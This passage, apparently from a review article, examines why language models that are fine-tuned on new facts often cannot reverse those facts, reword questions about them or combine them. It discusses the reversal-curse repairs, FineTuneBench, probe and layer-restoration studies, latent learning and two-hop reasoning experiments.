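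| Data | BERT-style training | Masked fine-tuning | Name that comes first never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-symbol facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

BERT and Gemma differ in much more than their training, so the gap between 86.4 and 45.0 per cent on the celebrities does not show which training method is better. BERT's score is surprising given Kitouni and colleagues' argument, because BERT trained with a fixed 15 per cent of tokens hidden. But it trained for 100,000 steps, so the rare cases in which a whole name was hidden may have been enough to produce that score.

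The last column is the most informative. In these runs, the researchers still hid the other words but never the source entity, the one that comes first in the training sentence ("Daphne Barrington" in our example). The models processed the name and the film together in every example, but they could not answer any reversed questions. Gemma had to write the name in its output during training, but it could copy the name from the prompt and never had to infer it from the film.

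Another of their experiments suggests that the same holds in the other direction. They trained a BERT-style model to predict the first entity and the relation but never the second entity. The model scored zero when asked for the second entity in the original word order, although it had used that entity as a clue throughout training. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that never has to output certain names may be unable to produce them whether or not it has stored the link.

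Successful models learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Kitouni and colleagues checked for the same mistake with chains of three entities. Models trained on reversed text with names intact wrongly reversed the relation 44 per cent of the time, but adding markers around the reversed parts eliminated the error. A repaired model can therefore preserve the direction of the relation. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that, judged by behaviour alone, this might count as the generalisation they were looking for.

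### Comparing the two directions inside the model

Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined activations in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that earlier work had likened to a memory. They recorded the activations when the model was about to name the second entity from the first, and again for the reverse. They used the angle between the two sets of activations to measure how far apart they were, and averaged it over 20 facts.

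The two sets were far apart, and in the BERT-style model a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact. If the model had one representation of the fact for both directions, the two sets should have been much closer to each other than to the sets for other facts.

Two distant representations could still be related by a consistent rule. In some language models, subtracting the representation of "man" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a similar regularity by subtracting the representation of each reversed fact from that of the original. They did the same for pairs of different facts and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

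With masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. With BERT-style training, it mainly confused them with pairs of facts about the same first entity. Because nothing in these representations marked a fact and its reverse as a pair, the researchers concluded that the models had probably stored the reverse as an additional entry.

### Do these tests establish two entries?

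The distance test has a weakness that would apply to larger models too. It compares activations from just before the answer, when the model is about to produce a film for one prompt and a name for the other. Those activations should differ even if the model derives both answers from one stored fact. A useful baseline would be the distance between the same two questions when the fact is in the prompt, where models can usually reverse it. If that distance were just as large, the test would provide little evidence about how the model stores the fact.

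Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that the classifier would miss a nonlinear mapping between a fact and its reverse, but it would also miss some linear ones. Suppose each fact were a point on a circle and its reverse always lay a quarter-turn further round. The same rotation, which is linear, would then convert every fact into its reverse. But the differences between each fact and its reverse would point in all directions, much like the differences between unrelated facts, so the classifier would do no better than chance.

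Other evidence on the geometry is mixed. Kitouni and colleagues plotted a small model's representations of entities after training it with a varying share of hidden words. The plot suggested a consistent shift between groups of entities, which ordinary training did not produce. This is only a visual impression from two dimensions, and it concerns entities rather than whole facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests also disagree about which training method groups facts more strongly by entity, with the distance test favoring masked fine-tuning and the classifier favoring BERT-style training.

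The training experiments are better evidence for two entries. If these networks could easily learn a general mapping from a fact to its reverse, they should have learned it from next-token training on the three-symbol facts. The training set contained 39,800 sequences of facts shown in both directions and only 200 facts shown in one, yet the model got almost none of those 200 right in reverse. Masked training might produce a mapping that next-token training does not, but the repairs don't need one, because they train the missing link for each fact individually.

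Networks may still be able to store both directions as one fact. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* reports a design that learned to reverse facts without special data augmentation or bidirectional masking. It builds on an architecture that learns to predict internal representations, and adding memory layers that keep different concepts apart improved it further. If the design works because it uses the same concept of an entity in both directions, it may come closer to holding one fact than the other repairs do.

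### What a correct reversed answer shows after a repair

Once a repair has trained the link from the film to the name, a model that holds two separate one-way associations will also answer the reversed question correctly. A correct answer therefore shows that the model learned the second link, but not necessarily that it holds a single fact independent of direction.

Separate storage does not rule out declarative knowledge either, since the working definition concerns what a model can do with a fact. Two entries might be as useful as one if they worked for every task and stayed consistent with each other. An experimenter could test consistency by fine-tuning a repaired model on a correction in one direction, such as "Daphne Barrington directed 'Abyssal Melodies', not 'A Journey Through Time'", and then asking who directed each film. If the model still named Barrington as the director of the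 old film, the correction would have changed only one of the entries.

Wording can also limit a model that trains in both directions. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on questions in a single format. The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 46.7 per cent on the reversed question, "Who is B's child?", and only 24.5 per cent on "Whose child is A?", which is another way of asking for A's parent. In this test, rewording the question lowered accuracy more than reversing it did. When the training question was "A is whose child?" instead, accuracy on "Whose child is A?" rose to 83.3 per cent and accuracy on "Who is A's parent?" fell to 6.2 per cent.

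## What happens when the form of the question changes?

A reversed question still requires the model to produce a name or a title, as the training text did. Other questions about the same fact may ask whether a statement is true, offer four answers to choose from, or ask how one person compares with another. A model with declarative knowledge of the fact should answer all of these correctly if it can do so when the fact is in its prompt.

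### Yes/no questions and comparisons

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether customers could add facts to five models through the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell. They invented 25 people with random strings for names, such as Falekefud Rabajevu, and gave each a weight, height, age, occupation, favourite colour and home town. They turned each of the 150 facts into one question with a short answer and trained the models on these pairs for up to 30 passes. They then reworded the questions and wrote yes/no questions ("Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?") and comparisons ("Is Labigih heavier than Faqapi?").

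| Questions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Reworded questions | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Yes/no, before and after training | 38%, 45% | 63%, 54% | 57%, 61% |
| Comparisons, before and after training | 37%, 30% | 35%, 29% | 34%, 39% |

Google's two Gemini 1.5 models never gave more than 5 per cent of the trained answers about these people, and mostly kept replying that no such person existed. Their failures on the other questions are therefore not evidence of how well a learned fact generalises.

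The OpenAI models learned the answers but hardly improved on questions that required using them. After training, GPT-4o gave Zihipel's weight as 189 pounds, yet answered "No" when asked whether Zihipel was over 150 pounds. Wu and colleagues conclude that no model improved on comparisons, although their table shows GPT-4o rising by 5 points. That rise and the best gain on yes/no questions, from 38 to 45 per cent, are weak evidence of improvement, because 7 points on 150 questions is about ten answers, and the researchers reported each fine-tuned model's best score from several lengths of training.

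A starting score of 38 per cent is also odd, because a model answering at random would score about 50 per cent if "yes" and "no" were right equally often. The low score suggests that the untrained model often gave neither answer. GPT-4o, for example, initially apologised that it could find no information when asked about Zihipel's weight. A fine-tuned model that guessed "yes" or "no" instead of apologising would score higher without using any fact.

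This is only weak evidence that a change of format defeats a fine-tuned model. Each fact had one wording in training, and GPT-4o also failed most of the reworded questions, so its trouble with yes/no questions is unsurprising. GPT-4o mini is the more interesting case because it answered 89 per cent of the reworded questions. But "Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?" changes more than the format, since the model must also retrieve 189 and compare it with 150 without writing anything down. "Does Zihipel weigh 189 pounds?", mixed with questions that gave a wrong weight, would have changed only the format. Wu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with models that had not been fine-tuned. That comparison doesn't show how well the same models would have done with the profiles in their prompts.

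Yes/no scores can also reflect a tendency to give one answer, even when the model's activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models (models not trained to follow instructions) that judged negated statements about cities and countries. Both answered "False" almost every time, although a probe could recover the correct answer from their activations. Further training on example responses corrected their answers.

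Two other parts of *FineTuneBench* avoid yes/no answers. In one, the models learned facts from news stories, such as a first-pitch temperature of 103 degrees at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024. When the researchers changed the year in the question to 2030, the fine-tuned model still answered 103 degrees. The OpenAI models declined to answer at most 10 per cent of the news questions that had been changed to a future date. The models seem to have responded to a familiar string of words, though every training question came with an answer, so they had seen no examples of declining.

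In the other part, the models were taught invented names for functions in Scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. They could state 94 to 100 per cent of the new names but wrote code with the right one only 6 to 18 per cent of the time. In one case GPT-4o had learned that "chi2" was now "chi_squared", but when asked for a line of code it wrote "chi2_stat", which is neither the old name nor the new one. Here the new name also had to compete with one that had appeared many times in the model's pretraining data. The OpenAI models did better with updated medical guidelines, applying 30 to 54 per cent of them correctly to descriptions of patients. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model already has several plausible treatments to choose from, so training only has to shift that choice, whereas a renamed function requires a name it has never seen.

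### Stating a fact directly or indirectly

Models can fail in similar ways even after training on ten wordings of each fact, though training on only one could explain many of the failures above. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu invented 20 countries, each with a capital that is famous for an animal. For instance, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lions. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of two sets of texts.

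The first set stated each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The second conveyed it indirectly, typically in a text that gave four cities a colour each, with Copperton in green, and ended with the sentence "The capital city of Andoria is colored in green." The colours and the other three cities varied at random, so the model could predict "green" reliably only if it connected Andoria with Copperton.

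For LLaMA 3 8B, the two sets led to the same score on direct questions and very different scores on everything else:

| Question | Example | Direct statements | Indirect statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Which animal is Copperton famous for?" | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four animals to choose from | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed | "Which city is famous for its lion?" | 52.5% | 97.5% |
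| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-hop | "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?" | 38.8% | 92.5% |

After training on direct statements, the model could produce "lion" every time but often failed to pick it from a list of four. It still scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it was using the fact some of the time. The researchers had chosen the training settings for each set of texts to maximise the multiple-choice score, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the failures. A 70-billion-parameter version did no better, scoring 42.5 per cent on multiple choice and 35.0 per cent on two-hop questions, although the researchers trained this version by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

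Zhang, Li and Wu interpret the difference as follows: direct statements mostly teach the model that certain words occur together, while indirect ones force it to learn the fact. The scores are impressive, but some of them have simpler explanations. Only one of the three templates for the indirect texts uses colours. The other two are multiple-choice questions followed by the letter of the right answer, and the researchers point out that training on these makes the multiple-choice score meaningless. If the training included those templates, the 98.8 per cent can't count as evidence.

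The two-hop score is harder to dismiss, but the colour texts have much the same structure as a two-hop question. The model must get from Andoria to Copperton and then from Copperton to green, so training on these texts gives it practice in using the capital as an intermediate step without naming it. The model still generalised from this closely related task, because the test required it to recall an animal from its weights, whereas the training texts included the colour.

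The indirect texts still leave some co-occurrence. Within a single text, Copperton appears alongside Andoria no more often than the other three cities do, but across all the texts about Andoria, it is the only city certain to appear. The bigger change is that the model must now predict a colour or a letter that depends on the fact.

Training on indirect statements had a smaller advantage with real facts, which came from changes recently recorded on Wikipedia. LLaMA 3 8B answered about 98 per cent of the single-fact questions after training on either direct or indirect statements. On questions that combined several facts, it scored 27.4 per cent before fine-tuning, 61.3 per cent after direct statements and 74.6 per cent after indirect ones.

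### Two ratios for telling facts from word associations

Zhang, Li and Wu also looked for the difference in the model's probabilities. Their comparison ratio sets the right answer against a wrong one of the same kind:

comparison ratio = P("Copperton", given "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Greystone", given "The capital city of Andoria is")

Their negation ratio keeps the answer and adds "not" to the sentence:

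negation ratio = P("Copperton", given "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton", given "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Suppose a model gives Copperton a probability of 0.90 after "is" and Greystone 0.003. The comparison ratio is then 300, so the model clearly associates Andoria with the right city. If Copperton's probability after "is not" is 0.82, the negation ratio is only about 1.1, because the model predicts Copperton whether the sentence affirms the fact or denies it. A model that lowered the probability to 0.03 after "not" would have a negation ratio of 30. (These probabilities are made up for illustration.)

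Models trained on direct statements had high comparison ratios, but their negation ratios were close to 1. Models trained on the indirect texts had both ratios clearly above 1. Zhang, Li and Wu take this as a sign that the models trained on direct statements had learned which words go together, while those trained on the indirect texts had learned the fact.

The comparison ratio cannot support that conclusion alone, since a memorised string would raise it as much as a fact would. The conclusion therefore also depends on the negation ratio, which more recent work makes look less reliable. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not" and similar words to questions that eight models could already answer. The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, for example by replying "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"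 The figure was 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Yet it is implausible that these models have learned only that "Madrid" and "Spain" often occur together.

Yoon and colleagues also found that the models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. They traced this to how negation affects the models' processing. It weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative of the same kind that they tend to produce, but the models still give the original answer if it has enough support. Fine-tuning on ten wordings of a fact until the model predicts them almost perfectly should give the answer strong support, so a negation ratio near 1 may partly reflect confidence.

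The probe results in *Represented but misread* support the same conclusion. When the researchers trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones, it sorted them the wrong way round. It was detecting whether the city was in the country, regardless of "not". Those base models had information about which cities were in which countries, but their general signal for truth did not account for negation.

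The contrast between the two sets of texts still partly holds despite this criticism, because the models and the test were the same for both. But the direct statements included the exact sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", which none of the indirect texts did. The ratio may therefore measure how strongly the model had memorised that sentence, and provide little evidence about whether it had also learned the fact in a more usable form.

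### Undoing the training layer by layer

Fine-tuning changes the weights in every layer of a model. To find out which changes mattered for which questions, Zhang, Li and Wu undid them in stages. They restored the first layer to its values before fine-tuning, then the first two, and so on to the top, testing the model each time. They then did the same from the top layer downwards. If accuracy fell steeply when they restored a group of layers, the model's answers had depended on the changes fine-tuning made there.

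After a model was trained on direct statements, its answers to direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Its multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers, and restoring the middle layers made no difference to them. After a model was trained on the indirect texts, its answers to both kinds of question depended on the lowest third. The researchers conclude that word associations lie mostly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

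Zhang, Li and Wu therefore reset the upper two-thirds of the layers and trained the model again on the same direct statements. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2 to 71.3 per cent and two-hop accuracy from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent. Training only the lower layers gave scores of 51.2 and 40.5 per cent, although it should have helped as well if those layers were simply where facts are stored. They suggest that a model trained this way learns the word associations in the lower layers instead. Where a model stores something therefore depends partly on which layers training can change, and a layer's position does not reliably show what kind of learning it contains.

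The layer results may have another explanation. A direct question requires the model to output "Copperton", while a multiple-choice question requires only a letter. Changes in the middle layers that make "Copperton" more likely as the next word would help only with the direct question, even if both answers began from the same link in the lower layers. This would also explain the results for the indirect texts, which end in a colour or a letter and so train the model less to produce the city's name straight after the country's. If so, the experiment distinguishes connecting a country with its capital from producing the capital's name, but does not by itself distinguish a fact from a word association.

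### Why did half of the reversed answers succeed?

After fine-tuning on direct statements, LLaMA 3 8B answered 52.5 per cent of the reversed questions correctly, whereas GPT-3 got almost none right in the celebrity experiment. The tests differed in several ways. Zhang, Li and Wu put five worked examples in each prompt, which show the model what kind of answer to give. They also used only 20 countries and 20 cities, though a model that knew this and guessed would be right 5 per cent of the time. These differences might raise the score by a few percentage points, but not by fifty.

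The training sentences are a much more likely cause. Berglund and colleagues kept the name and the description in the same order in all 30 paraphrases, while Zhang, Li and Wu varied the order. At least six of their ten wordings for capitals put the city first, as in "Copperton is the capital of Andoria", and at least three of the wordings for animals put the animal first. The training data therefore already contained many of the "reversed" links, which makes the model's low score surprising. The published average doesn't separate questions about countries, where most of the wordings ran in the right direction, from questions about cities, where fewer did.

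The indirect texts aren't a clean test of reversal either. In the colour texts, the model reads a list of cities that includes Copperton before it has to predict "Andoria", and this order trains a weak link from the capital to the country. So neither score contradicts the finding that models trained on a fact in one order fail when tested in the other.

### Choosing a reversed answer from a list

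Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, went back to the invented celebrities, whose facts do keep a fixed order. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then asked each question in both open and multiple-choice form. The four options all came from people whose facts had the same order in training.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
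|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name (reversed) | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Description (reversed) | 5–11% | 24–28% |

The ranges cover all six models. The open scores include partial credit for matching words, so even the small non-zero ones may not represent correct answers.

For facts that put the name first, the reversal failure seemed to disappear when the question came with a list of options. A model that could not produce the name of the director of "A Journey Through Time" could usually pick Daphne Barrington from four names. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models link the name and the description to the same person but cannot recall the name from the description.

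However, the options put Barrington's name in the prompt, so the model can go from her name to her film, which is the direction it trained on, and check whether the film matches the question. It can do the same for the other three names. This requires only an association from name to film, so a correct answer is not evidence of a link from the film to the name. Berglund and colleagues' probability test supports this interpretation. Given only the description, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, as one would expect if the model needs the name as a cue.

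The results for facts that put the description first are stranger. When asked openly who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the models could usually name Uriah Hawthorne. When asked to choose between his name and three others, they did no better than guessing, even though the question was in the trained direction. A general difficulty with multiple-choice questions can't explain this, because the same models handled them well for the other celebrities. Simple co-occurrence can't explain it either, since Hawthorne's name appeared with his work just as regularly as Barrington's did with hers.

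To explain this, Lin and colleagues propose that models start from names when they recall facts about people. They tested this by asking models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The fact began with a name 70 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the question. In one answer, Llama-2-13B wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose Pendleton. Starting from the name works for Barrington because training linked her name to her film, but it fails for Hawthorne because training linked his work to his name and not the reverse.

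Writing out the fact first helped somewhat with questions like the one about Hawthorne. Accuracy rose from 27–29 per cent to 42–48 per cent for three of the four models tested this way, and barely changed for the fourth. For people like Barrington, writing out the fact first raised all four models' accuracy when the question gave the name and asked for the description, but lowered it when the question gave the description and asked for the name. The explanation also fits a measure of how much each part of the prompt influenced the chosen option. In the middle and later layers, names had more influence than descriptions, wherever they appeared in the prompt.

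The habit may come from pretraining. Lin and colleagues sampled English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person and found that the person's name was the grammatical subject in 77 per cent of them. They found a similar pattern with invented books, where models could use the answer options only if the title came before the plot in the training text. Models with 70 billion parameters behaved like the smaller ones.

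Changing the training did not easily fix the problem. When facts were written with the description first, multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance even after 20 passes through the training data instead of 3. Mixing in multiple-choice questions about another group of people, or fine-tuning on such questions afterwards, improved answers about that group only. In Allen-Zhu and Li's work with biographies, training on questions about some people had greatly improved answers about others, but those biographies put the name first and covered far more people.

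Lin and colleagues also tested the bidirectional blank-filling that repairs reversal. For facts that put the name first, the repaired Llama-2 7B scored 92.1 per cent on open reversed questions but only 55.2 per cent when given four options, below the 64.8 per cent it scored without the repair. For facts that put the description first, its multiple-choice answers were still no better than guesses. A model can evidently have a link in the direction a question needs and still not use it when the question takes another form.

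### Do newer models still have these gaps?

For facts from pretraining, the gaps are now much smaller. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on questions that closely followed the wording of a Wikipedia page and on natural rewordings of them. They found no significant difference in 104 comparisons, whereas GPT-4o fell from 91 to 19 per cent in Wu and colleagues' *FineTuneBench*. Newer models account for some of that contrast, but a fact on Wikipedia has also usually appeared in many other places and wordings, while Wu and colleagues trained their models on only one wording of each fact.

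Their multiple-choice results resemble Lin and colleagues'. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. As with the invented celebrities, though, the options let a model work from each candidate in the more familiar direction. Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, by letting the model propose and check its own candidates.

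Facts rarely mentioned in pretraining remain harder to use, and they are the closest pretraining equivalent to facts from a small fine-tuning set. When Calderon and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the original passage up to the missing fact, it could complete 94.5 per cent of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 per cent from the most visited. When asked ordinary questions about the facts it could complete, without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. The model had stored nearly all of the rare facts in some form, but often could not recall them without the surrounding text.

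There is less sign of improvement on newly trained facts. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled at least 97 per cent of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the questions that required combining two of them. A diffusion model from He and colleagues, also from 2026, lost most of its accuracy when only the form of a question changed.

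A second round of training can make some of these facts easier for a model to recall. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model first memorised 100 facts for each of five relations, then trained on only some of them with ordinary prompts. When tested on all the facts with prompts it had never seen, it did better than a model that had only memorised them, and more varied prompts in the second round helped further. Jang and colleagues found a similar benefit when training on varied requests came before memorisation.

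## Is an unusable fact missing from the weights, or stored where reasoning cannot reach it?

When a model fails a question about a fact it was trained on, the link it needs may never have been stored in its weights. Or the weights may hold everything it needs, but the model fails to combine it while computing the answer. Since the wrong answer looks the same in both cases, researchers have tried to tell them apart by putting the training facts back into the prompt, moving activations from one layer to another, and letting the model write out its reasoning.

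### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on the same data. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 sentences about the invented celebrities from the reversal experiments. Some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, and the rest appeared in both orders. For in-context learning, they left the weights unchanged and put the whole dataset in the prompt. In both cases, they then gave the model descriptions of the name-first celebrities and checked which of four names it assigned the highest probability.

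The model was almost always right when the dataset was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. As with GPT-3, a weakness in reasoning therefore cannot explain the failure.

But a score near zero is odd, because guessing would give 25 per cent, and the model scored about that before it had any of the data. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to predict, whatever the description. That bias would hide a weak link from the description to the right name, so this result alone cannot show that the link was missing. Berglund and colleagues' finding that the right name was no more probable than a random one is better evidence that such a link is missing.

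The advantage of putting the data in the prompt also depends on the material. It was smaller for a hundred nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words considerably lowered accuracy with the dataset in the prompt. On some tests, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Accuracy with the data in the prompt is therefore a useful baseline, but it doesn't measure everything a model could do with a fact.

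Models don't learn better from the prompt in general. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models strings generated by artificial grammars, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then tested whether the models assigned higher probabilities to new valid strings than to invalid ones. Fine-tuning worked better for new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on other languages. This is compatible with the celebrity result. The rules of a grammar shape every training string, so a model has to learn the rules to predict the strings well. But it can predict a name-first sentence perfectly without learning to go from the description to the name.

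### Reversals by association

Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones, but kept the categories' relations and properties. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". They then wrote 2,200 short articles about this world. A model trained on "gruds are a type of abmes" had to recognise that "abmes include gruds". The wrong options came from true statements about other things in the dataset, so the model could not reject them merely because the words never appeared together. Gemini did better than chance on these questions after fine-tuning, but worse than when it had the articles in its prompt.

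The researchers suggest that the model got the answer from neighbouring facts. Suppose a model trains on "birds include eagles" and must judge whether "eagles are a type of bird" is true. If other texts mention that eagles have wings and that birds have wings, the model can associate eagles with birds through wings, and favour the right answer without using the sentence about eagles and birds. The same association would lead it to conclude wrongly that bats are birds, since bats also have wings.

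Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested this explanation with models trained from scratch on a larger version of the same world. In one version of the test, shared features made the right answer easy to guess. In the other, the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, so they had much the same features. The models did fairly well on reversals in the first version but worse in the second, so some of their success had come from association.

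This makes reversed questions harder to use as a test of knowledge. Neighbouring facts cannot easily explain a correct answer about an isolated film director, but a model might answer correctly about a new drug or law by drawing on what it knows about similar ones.

### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model can reverse a fact in its prompt but not one in its weights, it can write out the reversal before training. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to write rewordings and consequences of each training sentence. They also gave it the full dataset and asked it to infer what followed from one chosen document combined with the others. They added this text to the training data and fine-tuned the model on it. The fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrities as the original model with the dataset in its prompt, and often did better on the invented animals and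 objects.

The method clearly works, but it does not necessarily make the model more flexible. One worked example in the prompt for single sentences turned "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". A model following that example would write many of the reversed statements that the test later asks about. Fine-tuning on them teaches the reversed direction directly, as training on reversed text does. The main difference is that a language model does the reversing and can keep the grammar and meaning intact.

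To test whether augmentation teaches a general ability, one could add inferences for most of the facts and test the model on the rest. In a similar experiment in the latent-learning study, a model trained from scratch on thousands of facts in both directions still could not reverse the few it had seen in only one direction. This matches Coda-Forno and colleagues' result with three-symbol facts. Augmentation therefore probably helps through the particular inferences it adds.

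Two other results fit this interpretation. One test remained difficult after augmentation: the training data gave only a category's parent, and the model had to infer everything else about the category. Putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped either, and a model cannot write training text for inferences it fails to draw. Augmentation also worked better when each generated sentence became a separate training example. As with Park and colleagues' news items, a model may learn less from a sentence that it can predict from the one before.

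Some of the benefit of added text may also arise when the model answers the question. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented mathematical procedure from eight examples. Performance improved when a note identifying the type of expression came before each training answer, but not when it came after. The model can use a note that comes first while it writes the answer, so this improvement may come more from written reasoning than from better storage.

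### Latent learning and the retrieval of past texts

"Latent learning" is a term from psychology for learning something that isn't useful at the time. In experiments from the late 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water there. When the experimenters later returned them to the mazes hungry or thirsty, they hurried to whichever they needed. The latent-learning study argues that language models mostly fail to learn this way, because training changes their weights only in ways that help with the prediction at hand.

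Its clearest demonstration uses invented codes. Each of 4,096 codebooks has an identifier and converts 40 input symbols into output symbols. The training texts contained the full definition of every codebook, as well as messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain symbols out of all the messages, so these appeared only in the definitions. The trained model could

- recite a codebook's definition, including those symbols, when given the identifier
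- encode messages containing those symbols when the definition was in the prompt
- encode new messages with the codebook's other symbols from memory

Yet when the model had to encode the left-out symbols from memory, its accuracy was close to zero. The information was certainly in the weights, since the model could recite it. The model could also apply the information, but it could not do both at once.

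The encoding task gives the codebook's identifier, which is the cue that makes the model recite the definition. If the model wrote out the definition first, it would have everything it needed to recover the code. A reversed question leaves out the cue. Asking who directed "A Journey Through Time" does not supply "Daphne Barrington", the name that makes the model produce the film, so the model has no equally simple way to recover the director.

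The researchers repaired both failures by putting past training texts in the prompt, at least one relevant and some irrelevant, during both training and testing. The model then did very well on reversals and on the left-out symbols. Retrieving only irrelevant texts did not help. The model also had to learn how to use the retrieved texts. When the researchers removed the training examples that stated a fact in both directions within one text, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12 per cent on reversals. A similar change left accuracy at about 6 per cent on the codes.

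Retrieval has a practical advantage over augmentation, because nobody has to guess in advance which inferences a later question will require. But in these experiments the researchers selected the relevant text themselves, and finding it among millions of texts is hard. The result is also weak evidence about what the weights store, because a model that reads "femp are more dangerous than glon" in its prompt could reverse the comparison even if training had stored nothing about either.

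### Combining two fine-tuned facts

A two-hop question can test whether a model can use facts it has stored, without requiring it to reverse either one. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 married couples, with two linked facts for each. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions and answers about each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 couples, the training data also included questions about where the first person's spouse was born, with answers both with and without written reasoning steps. They then tested the models on that question for the other 243 couples.

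All four models learned the individual facts almost perfectly and usually answered the combined question correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also found that the right city was about as probable as a random city from the other test answers.

Two one-way associations, from "Russ" to "Hay" and from "Hay" to "Showing", are enough to explain this pattern. Llama could recall each fact from its own cue, but "Russ" alone did not trigger both steps. Once "Hay" was written, it could cue "Showing". Llama also needed some practice at writing out the steps. Without examples of step-by-step answers in its training data, it recalled the individual facts just as well but was much worse at combining them in writing.

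Llama could sometimes answer immediately when both facts were in the prompt, or when it had been trained on documents that contained both facts about a couple, one after the other. Balesni and colleagues point out that such documents make "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing", so a model trained on them may succeed without combining the two facts. When facts about ten other couples were placed between the two, accuracy fell to chance, although the right city remained slightly more probable than a random one.

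The strongest evidence that a model can use a fine-tuned fact in further reasoning comes from tests that combine it with a fact from pretraining. The researchers taught Llama that fictional people had links to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked for a property of the real thing, such as the year the person's favourite language was released. The model recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the pretraining facts. It answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly without writing out any intermediate steps, which is clearly above chance. No training text could have linked the fictional people to these answers, so the model must have combined the two facts internally.

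So a model can sometimes reason with a fact it learned through fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues suspect that models struggle to combine two new facts because of the name that connects them. Training on the marriage teaches the model to output "Hay", while training on the birthplace teaches it what follows when "Hay" is an input. The internal form of the name that suits one role may not suit the other. Ma and colleagues' simple model of reversal also separates the two roles. Pretraining may already have connected them for "Scala", which would explain why that combination sometimes works, but Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference.

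### Moving a representation to another layer

Dai and colleagues looked inside the model for facts that it had stored but was not using. One of their biomedical questions asks which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryo. The model has learned separately that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. As the model processes the question, each layer updates its internal representation of the word "embryo". The researchers tested whether the representation from one layer would be more useful in another, with a procedure they call self-patching:

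1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and save the representation of "embryo" after every layer.
2. Choose a source layer and a target layer.
3. Run the same question again, and at the target layer replace the representation of "embryo" with the one saved from the source layer.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and check the answer.
5. Repeat for every pair of layers.

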